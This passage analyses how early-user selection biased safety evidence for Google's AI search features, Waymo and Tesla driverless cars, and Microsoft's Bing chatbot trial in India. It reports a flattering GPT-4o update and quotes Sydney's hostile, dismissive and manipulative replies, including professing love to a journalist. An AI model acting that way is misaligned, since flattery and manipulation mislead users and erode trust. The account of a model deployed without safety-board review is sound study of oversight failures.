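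Opt-in selection probably mattered more for what people did with the wrong answers. Search Labs users had asked for AI-written answers and knew they were trying an experiment. After the release, the answers appeared at the top of the page whether people wanted them or not. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that many people may not realise that AI wrote the answers. An enthusiast would share a wrong answer as a joke, but someone else could take it as advice. Google's account gives no separate error rates for volunteers, the March group and the public, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement.

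Google reported finding policy violations, such as harmful or obscene content, on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This is reassuring about the worst content, but an answer can be wrong without violating a policy. The rate also counts each unique query once, whether one person or a million people saw the answer. Google said it had made more than a dozen improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts.

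### AI Mode and its power users

A year later, Google relied even more openly on enthusiasts for AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. *A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025) describes how "AI power users", people already proficient with AI, helped guide its early development. Google's staff and trusted testers tried it next. In March 2025, Google opened it to volunteers in Search Labs, beginning with paying subscribers, and wrote in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* that it wanted feedback from people "most eager to try it out".

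Google then showed AI Mode to a small percentage of Americans outside Search Labs. Google's *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode* said this was because power users were finding it so helpful. Their approval was a fair reason to try it on other people, but it was little evidence of whether those people would come to harm. Users can like a system for the same quality that makes it harmful, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. Google released AI Mode in the US about three months after the Search Labs launch. Its help page *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* still invites volunteers aged 13 and over to try new features before they reach everyone else.

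In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post and a group of librarians put 30 difficult questions to nine AI search tools. AI Mode scored highest, but with only 60.2 out of 100, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed*. The test was designed to find weaknesses, so the score doesn't measure how often AI Mode fails on everyday searches.

Results for AI Overviews vary just as much with the questions. The AI company Oumi tested them for the New York Times on more than 4,000 factual questions from a standard benchmark, as The Decoder reported in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. Only 39% of the later answers were both correct and fully supported by the web pages they cited. Google objected that the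 benchmark's questions were unlike real searches and that some of its reference answers were wrong. The first objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to a year of searches by volunteers.

Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending on Google in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport, and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked 3,611 health questions in September 2026, which were more detailed than the trending queries. They estimated that the cited pages did not support about 43% of the statements the team could check. The two teams used different checking methods, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap. Within the health study, however, support fell from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, before correcting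 for the checker's strictness. For 2,065 of the health questions, doctors had identified a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

### Do enthusiasts push harder than the public?

A developer could argue that enthusiasts test a product more harshly than the public does. They use it for hours, try strange things and enjoy finding faults, so if it does them little harm, it should do other users even less.

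For some harms, this is a good argument. Enthusiasts are more likely to find security holes, ways around safety rules and faults that appear only in very long conversations, because finding these depends mainly on how many things people try and how unusual those things are. If a harm grows with use, such as losing sleep to a chatbot, the rate per person will also tend to be higher among heavy users than among users in general, other things being equal.

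The argument is much weaker for harms that depend on someone believing a bad answer. For these,

harms per person = uses × chance of a bad answer × chance of acting on it

Suppose an enthusiast asks 100 questions a month, many of them difficult, and 2% of the answers are bad. An ordinary user asks ten easier questions, and 1% of the answers are bad. The enthusiast gets two bad answers a month and the ordinary user gets 0.1. But if the enthusiast acts on 1% of bad answers and the ordinary user on 30%, the enthusiast suffers 0.02 harms a month and the ordinary user 0.03. The enthusiast has tested the product 20 times as hard and still come to less harm. (These figures are invented.)

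Less experienced people may also see more AI answers per search. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed an overview for 65% of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of other queries, and suggested that this exposes inexperienced searchers to overviews more than those who type a few keywords. This may not hold for Google's own enthusiasts, since Marini reports that people who liked AI Overviews also asked longer and more complex questions.

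Most enthusiasts also won't test the kinds of prompts that matter for someone in trouble. An adult who spends all day trying to make a search engine fail is unlikely to type what a frightened 15-year-old would. For *Google Search*, researchers at the children's media charity Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between May and July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. They judged that 214 of their mental health prompts to each product called for a crisis line or medical referral. AI Overviews gave a suitable one in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%. Google said it could not reproduce the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The article also noted that the charity receives funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but says its funders play no part in testing.

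Heavy users are also unlikely to be the most sceptical. Which?, a British consumer group, surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025. Among those who used AI to search the web, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. Frequent users may trust AI more because it has given them good results, or people who already trust AI may use it more. If heavy users act on more of the bad answers they receive, an early cohort full of them could suffer more harm than the public, as the developer's argument requires. But people who trust an answer are less likely to notice that it was wrong, so the developer might hear about fewer of those harms.

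## Driverless cars: easy cities, screened drivers and invited riders

Google's search volunteers selected themselves, but driverless car companies do most of the selecting. A company decides which streets its cars will use first and who may ride in them in the early months. If a human still has to supervise the car, the company can also decide whom to trust with that job. The choice of streets affects almost every kind of crash, and the choice of supervisors affects how often someone catches the car's mistakes. The choice of passengers has little effect on the driving but a large effect on what other people hear about it.

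### From the Phoenix suburbs to 15 cities

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carried its first regular passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads are wide and mostly straight, rain is rare and it almost never snows. From 2017 it offered rides to selected local residents, called early riders, who agreed to keep their experiences confidential. It opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. Launches followed in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

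Some of Waymo's early evidence from simulated crashes also came from the Phoenix area. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, describe a study in which Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around the suburb of Chandler and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. This result was encouraging for Chandler, but the simulations covered only the kinds of crashes that happen on roads in that area.

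Waymo's driverless mileage started small. It grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary. Waymo was open to the public in 10 US cities in early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

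Companies sometimes introduce a new vehicle at the same time as they expand into new areas. In August 2026, Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the California Public Utilities Commission, wrote to Waymo about a passenger safety plan that covered both new parts of the state and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If the crash rate changes after an expansion like this, the cause could be the new areas or the new vehicle.

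### School buses, floods and closed freeways

Several faults emerged as Waymo expanded, and they have quite different causes, not all of which trace back to an easy start in Phoenix.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, people recorded Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles by updating it remotely.

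Waymo attributed the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them getting in the way of buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and as a result a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The first known case was on 22 September. Five years of driving in Phoenix could not have shown this fault because the cars did not have it yet, so its appearance in the newer markets of Atlanta and Austin does not show that Phoenix was too easy to reveal it.

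After the release, the fault could have appeared in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as well as in Austin. Differences in detection may explain part of the pattern. The Austin bus in one later incident had cameras that film any vehicle passing its extended stop arm. By late November, the school district had documented 19 cases involving Waymo vehicles. Topka (2025) cited that number in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* when she asked Waymo, on NHTSA's behalf, what it was doing about them. Education Week (2026) reported that Los Angeles schools had no documented incidents, but a lack of documented incidents is weak evidence that none happened if a district has few cameras on its buses.

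Waymo had updated every car by 17 November, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix.

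The flooding fault fits the easy-city explanation better. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. In May it suspended service altogether in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas (SFist, 2026).

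Phoenix gets violent summer storms, so this fault could have appeared there, but it had few chances to. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed from the four cities up to 2024, two happened on wet roads. Millions of mostly dry miles provide plenty of evidence about ordinary driving but very little about how a car behaves when it reaches a flooded underpass.

The third fault appeared in Waymo's oldest markets. Waymo kept its driverless service off freeways until late 2025, when it began offering freeway trips in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to customers who, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, had selected a "freeway" preference in the app. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that by June 2026 there had been 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According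 to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the fault occurred because the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo paused freeway trips in May, but its cars later had trouble on freeways again. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three cars entering an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another trying to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents, but it stopped freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also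 recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

By 2025 Phoenix looked like Waymo's best-tested city, with tens of millions of driverless miles, but none of the miles up to the end of 2024 were on freeways. Adding freeways changed the operational design domain within the same city, so a record of miles by city would not have shown that there were none on the type of road that mattered.

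Other faults depend more on rare events than on geography. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they struggled without working traffic lights. Phoenix could have had a large blackout first, but a city may go years without one. A blackout also affects every car in the area together. The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, so it greatly understates the risk of harms that affect many cars at once.

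Emergency crews, by contrast, work in every city every day. In July 2026, NHTSA gave robotaxi companies until the end of the month to stop their cars obstructing first responders, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Companies could have found this fault in their first cities, but it is likely to be more common in dense ones, where a stopped car is more likely to block the only way through.

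### Tesla's high scorers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla began testing a beta version with a small group of owners in October 2020. A year later it let other owners who had paid for FSD ask to join, but graded their driving first. The grade, called a Safety Score, ran up to 100 and fell if the owner braked hard, turned sharply, followed other cars too closely, set off collision warnings or lost access to Tesla's Autopilot by ignoring its reminders to pay attention. Tesla admitted owners with perfect scores first and lowered the threshold in steps. In November 2022 it opened the beta to every FSD buyer in North America.

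This selection matters much more for FSD than it would for a robotaxi. A robotaxi drives the same way whether its passenger is alert or asleep. With FSD, the driver is the last safeguard:

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × chance that the driver fails to correct one

Suppose FSD makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. If high scorers fail to correct one mistake in 1,000, they will have one crash per million miles. If later buyers fail to correct one in 200, they will have five, with exactly the same software. Suppose Tesla then halves the number of mistakes before opening the beta to everyone. The later buyers will still crash 2.5 times as often as the high scorers did, and a company that looked only at its improving software would expect the opposite. (These figures are invented.)

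The Safety Score was also an imperfect measure of how well an owner would supervise the software. It rewarded smooth driving over a short period when owners knew Tesla was grading them. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. An owner who scored 100 could be looking at a phone six months later. The early cohort's advantage may therefore fade before anyone else joins, and better software could speed this up because drivers would have fewer reminders that it makes mistakes.

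NHTSA later found problems with both the software and how drivers supervised it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled the FSD beta on about 363,000 cars after the regulator found that it could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. Drivers with high safety scores would have met these mistakes too, but were probably better at correcting them. In April 2024 NHTSA finished a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and concluded that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another inquiry, into reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane while using FSD.

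The Autopilot investigation is the best evidence that ordinary owners supervise badly enough to affect safety. It does not directly test the Safety Score, because drivers never needed a score to use Autopilot. Measuring how much Tesla's selection of drivers made the beta look safer would require separate crash rates for high scorers and later buyers, on similar roads and with the same software version.

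### Invited riders in Austin

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, it chose a friendly group of small investors and social media influencers as its first passengers, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla's Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (2025). Most of the influencers had come from out of town. Another guest, the financial analyst Dan Ives, was recommending Tesla's shares at the time and called the experience "very impressive", Fortune reported.

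Tesla also chose the place carefully. It used only 10 to 20 cars, in a part of the city that excluded the airport, between 6 a.m. and midnight, and warned that bad weather might interrupt the service. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of every car.

Despite this, the guests' own videos showed faults within a day. One car began a left turn, changed course and briefly drove in a lane for oncoming traffic while the driver behind honked. Its passenger, Rob Maurer, noted that it was on the wrong side of the double yellow lines but didn't consider this a safety issue, since nothing was coming. When another influencer pressed a button to make the car pull over, it stopped in the middle of the road. Two others had to chase their car on foot because it would not pick them up where they stood.

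Tesla's friendly passengers in Austin may have played down what they saw, but they were also broadcasting it. They probably reported a higher share of the faults visible from the back seat than Waymo's early riders in Phoenix, who were not free to tell anyone outside the company. Waymo may still have learned more from its riders, because they were local people making ordinary trips, while Tesla's guests took short trips just for the ride.

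A photograph of Tesla's control room on the first day showed 112 rides and 499 miles. Even if there were no crashes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the crash rate at one every 166 miles, whereas drivers in Austin have a police-reported crash about every 290,000 miles. The launch therefore provided no useful evidence about crashes. A swerve into the wrong lane that day is more informative. If it was the only one in the 499 miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 90 miles to one every 20,000. Even at the lowest rate in that range, a car driven an ordinary distance would do this every year or two. If other passengers missed or left out similar incidents, the true rate was higher.

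Passengers affect some harms because they choose the destinations and the hours, open doors into traffic and decide whether to wear seat belts. Of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in the IIHS crash data, five had at least one person unbelted. An influencer filming for followers is probably more likely to wear a seat belt than a tired member of the public riding at midnight.

By January 2026 Tesla had begun carrying some passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Its crash record is hard to compare with Waymo's because the comparison requires crashes per mile. IIHS points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and that other companies do not.

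### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Comparing how often driverless cars and people crash is difficult because their crashes are not counted consistently. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even the slightest contact to NHTSA, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' reports. They removed duplicates from 1,692 records, leaving 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, then excluded those that were not really crashes, that happened off public roads or in which the automation was not engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

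| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate of all crashes compared with humans | Waymo's rate of injury crashes compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 75% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
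| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result is weak evidence. Collision Repair Mag reports about 555,000 miles of driving there, and Waymo had only two crashes. Those figures are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from 87% below to nearly four times the human rate.

The other rows allow a rough test of whether Waymo's record in one city predicts its record in the next. If its advantage in Phoenix had carried over, there would have been about five crashes in Los Angeles and about nine in San Francisco. There were six in Los Angeles and 25 in San Francisco.

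That looks like a bad failure to predict results in a hard city from those in an easy one, but the human figures may explain part of it. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that San Francisco's result might reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. More than half of the human crashes on record in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with under 30% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting. For injury crashes, where such differences should matter less, Waymo's advantage was similar in all three cities. Phoenix's result would have predicted about four injury crashes in San Francisco, and there were five. With only 14 injury crashes in total, this is modest evidence that the advantage carried over fairly well between cities.

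It is essential to look at cities separately. Chen and Shladover criticised an earlier insurance study for combining Phoenix with San Francisco, which made it impossible to tell how much the cities' results differed. They compared companies within San Francisco instead. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than Uber's human drivers, while those of Cruise, which General Motors owned, had a higher rate. They thought the samples were too small to settle whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers. Cruise had claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million miles, but it shut down its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

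*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash rather than crash rates, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash less overall, but its results agree with those of studies that could use mileage.

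Jang also found that the reports he and IIHS both relied on have a weakness because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles made contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other one. A language model given only the written descriptions classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just seven of those crashes.

### Matching the streets and hours

Two drivers in the same city may face very different risks. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by road type or time of day, so they could not adjust for either.

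Chen, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo proposed a solution in 2024, which they called a dynamic benchmark. They divide a city into small areas, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight it by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

dynamic benchmark = sum over areas of (Waymo's share of miles × human crash rate)

The benchmark adjusts data on human drivers to match where Waymo's cars drive and, where the data allow, the times of day they drive. It is dynamic because it changes whenever the cars start driving in different places or at different hours. It is a special case of reweighting that adjusts the human data to match the cars, instead of adjusting the early cohort to match a later population.

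Suppose a city consists of quiet streets and a busy centre:

| | Quiet streets | Busy centre | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crashes per million miles | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Share of human miles | 80% | 20% | |
| Robotaxi crashes per million miles | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Share of robotaxi miles | 25% | 75% | |

The robotaxi crashes half as often as people on both kinds of street, but it looks slightly worse overall because it spends most of its time in the centre. The dynamic benchmark is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5, twice the robotaxi's rate. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues found that this adjustment raised the human crash rate in San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. Accounting for where the cars drive makes the comparison more accurate, although a company that adjusts its own benchmark invites suspicion.

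Now suppose the company expands to a second city, where half of the miles will be on quiet streets, 20% in a busy centre and 30% on icy roads. Police records show that people there crash 10 times per million miles on ice, so the human benchmark is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.6. The robotaxi's rate will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × its rate on ice. The record from the first city fits two outcomes equally well. If the robotaxi crashes half as often as people on ice, its overall rate will be 2.8, half the human one. If it crashes twice as often on ice, its overall rate will be 7.3, about 30% worse than people.

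The dynamic benchmark can provide the human drivers' figure of 10, because people have already driven on the ice, but it can't provide the robotaxi's figure. Even a carefully matched comparison in today's cities covers only roads that the car has already used. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

### What Waymo does before opening a city

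Before Waymo opens to the public in a new city, it maps the streets, tests its cars there with human supervisors and lets employees ride, rather than relying only on its results from Phoenix. In the example above, this means testing the cars on ice before selling rides. Paoletto describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads, and in summer 2026 Waymo planned to start with employee rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver.

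Waymo can also point to its record during rapid growth. In the IIHS study, its driverless travel rose from about 9 million miles in 2023 to 40 million in 2024, while its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues concluded that Waymo was maintaining its safety as it expanded, and noted that studies of earlier periods had found crash rates 55% and 64% lower than those of human drivers.

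This is a good reply for ordinary crashes. Suppose employees cover 200,000 miles in a new city. If the cars handled local roads so badly that they crashed 20 times per million miles, Waymo would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one crash. But if a local hazard caused trouble only once in a million miles, the same trial would have an 82% chance of missing it. Maps help with permanent features such as junctions and tram lines, but much less with a lane that a construction crew closed an hour ago.

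Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers put cars through simulated local traffic before any large deployment. To avoid simulating billions of uneventful miles, the testers would make dangerous situations more common than they really are, then correct for this when calculating the crash rate. For example, if drivers cut in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, the simulation can make it happen every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This could produce a useful crash rate for a city where the company has never carried a passenger. The tester still has to know how people drive there and think to include situations such as floods and school buses in the simulation.

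Crash rates also leave out much of what went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or in the Highway 101 incidents, so neither would have raised the figures in the table. Those figures stop at the end of 2024, before the faulty software release, the freeway service and most of the new cities. When the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video". That is sound advice for judging the average risk of a crash but less helpful for finding new faults, since media reports prompted the school-bus inquiry and cameras on Austin's buses supplied much of the evidence.

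## Trying a chatbot in another country first

Microsoft had an easier chance to learn about faults in its Bing chatbot than robotaxi companies, which learned about several of theirs from videos other people had taken. It tried the chatbot in India first, and a user there described its hostile replies on Microsoft's own support forum 76 days before the wider launch. Microsoft launched it anyway, and the New York Times soon reported the same kind of reply on its front page.

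### From India to 169 countries

In India in late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chat feature, codenamed Sydney, for its search engine Bing, according to a company statement quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). The trial later spread to what Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, called "several markets", probably including Indonesia.

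On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India complained on the forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. It had turned rude after she compared it to a robot called Sophia (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When she said she would report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." It also replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble ones other users published three months later.

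The support agent who answered had apparently never heard of the product and asked whether the post was about Bing. Other users added their experiences to the thread. In an exchange dated 5 December, the chatbot denied that Elon Musk owned Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation, according to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. The following February, another user had a similar argument with Bing about whether the year was 2022 or 2023, and Bing demanded an apology.

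Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waitlist. A week later it published *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of what it had learned from testers in 169 countries. Microsoft said that 71% of them gave the AI-written answers a thumbs up, but that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone the company had not intended. It suggested that this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, and others were using Bing for "social entertainment", a use that Microsoft "didn't fully envision".

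Microsoft added that most people would not run into the hostile tone, because it took a lot of prompting. The next day the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he was not happily married. On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

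The cap stopped people from having long chats without making the model better at them. A robotaxi company does much the same when it takes its cars off freeways. Digital Trends reported that Microsoft was already working on longer limits. Microsoft raised the cap to six turns within days and much further over the following months.

On 19 February Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A day later Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to the forum thread from November. Parakhin then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

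Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may have been true, but the company had also run a trial with real users, and one of them had found the problem by teasing the chatbot about a robot.

### Which model was in the trial?

Microsoft said in February 2023 that the trial had used "earlier models". In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a different account in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of the parts about India, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users there in 2022 without telling them, before OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft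 went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board.

That body was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold would need a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for GPT-4.

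Both accounts could be accurate if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test had begun but before the launch in February. In that case, most of the public got the model after a review, but people in India had already been using it without one. Some of OpenAI's directors didn't know about the test. Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

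Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

The "earlier models" statement was incomplete but may have been true. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a trial that began in late 2020 must have started with a different model. Sydney was the name of a feature, and Microsoft could change the model behind it. Nobody has published which model produced the replies of 23 November. GPT-4 is a reasonable guess, given the date and how closely the replies resemble those from February, when Bing ran on GPT-4.

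The strength of the trial as evidence depends on which models Sydney used and when. Parakhin was relying on a year without complaints. If Sydney used older models for most of that year, that year revealed little about the new Bing, however many people had used Sydney and however typical they were. If it used GPT-4 in the last few months, those months were much better evidence, but the complaints also arrived then. Microsoft could not reasonably count the quiet period in the new Bing's favour while dismissing the complaints because they were about an earlier model.

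Microsoft also had a warning from OpenAI, which built the model. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had said it might take time to reduce GPT-4's inaccurate and strange responses.

### Why the launch came as a surprise

Microsoft tried the chatbot on people in a few countries, then launched it to very different people and got a different result. Selection bias may explain part of what happened in February, but the results differed much less than the publicity did, and at least three other factors may have contributed.

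The users probably did differ. In the first two weeks, Microsoft gave access to more than one million people from the waitlist, including journalists and hobbyists who enjoyed provoking the chatbot. Roose, for instance, asked it to describe its darkest wishes. People who came across Sydney while searching in India may have been less inclined to try this. However, the woman who complained in November got a hostile reply without any special skill or much malice. If the Indian cohort was too gentle, that made the fault rarer but did not hide it.

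Differences in the chats themselves are a more promising explanation, because Microsoft linked the trouble to length. Chats of 15 or more questions had a higher harm rate, and a trial in which people mostly asked one or two questions would have included few of them. The early cohort did include some long chats, since Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* says that the complaints from the trial also followed long conversations. But Microsoft has never said how common long chats were in the trial, or how many people took part.

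Even with the right mix of chats, the trial would have produced far fewer hostile replies than the launch because it was smaller. Suppose one long chat in 100 turns hostile and short chats never do. In the invented figures below, long chats are five times as common in the preview as in the trial.

| | Trial | Trial with the preview's mix of chats | First week of the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,000,000 |
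| Share that are long | 0.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Long chats | 40 | 200 | 70,000 |
| Expected hostile chats | 0.4 | 2 | 700 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 86% | Almost 100% |

Correcting the mix of chats multiplies the expected number of hostile ones by five. Moving from the trial to the preview multiplies it by another 350, regardless of who took part. To the public, a fault that appears 700 times in a week looks like a new and serious problem, even if the rate per chat has hardly changed.

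A change of model would not be selection bias either. If the November replies came from an older model, Microsoft changed the system between stages and needed to test the new one. If they came from GPT-4, this explanation is limited to whatever Microsoft adjusted between November and February.

At least one person complained about what had happened, in English, on a forum that Microsoft ran. Someone at Microsoft read the post, but she didn't know what Sydney was, so she had no reason to pass it on. The team responsible for the chatbot did not find out, so the forum did not raise the reporting rate.

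This is the best explanation of why Microsoft was unprepared. A more representative group of users would have helped little, because they would have posted their complaints on the same forum. Selection bias may have made hostile replies rarer in the trial than in the preview, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell by how much without knowing how many chats of each length took place.

Microsoft could have investigated the forum complaints without delaying the launch. An engineer could have spent an afternoon holding long, irritable conversations with the chatbot to see what happened. Any large product attracts strange complaints, some of them invented, and it would have been unreasonable to delay a launch over a few posts. But if one in ten users who get a hostile reply reports it, there have probably been about ten such chats for each complaint. The remedy would also have taken little effort.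 Microsoft introduced the five-turn cap ten days after the launch and could have had it ready on the first day.

Microsoft could not have gotten the same warning from the thumbs-up figure, because it covered the search answers, and the chats that went wrong were a tiny share of what people did with Bing. Microsoft repeated the 71% figure in *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, a week after first reporting it. In the meantime, Roose's conversation had made the front page and Microsoft had limited chats to five turns. Either the company had not updated the figure or the ratings had barely changed.

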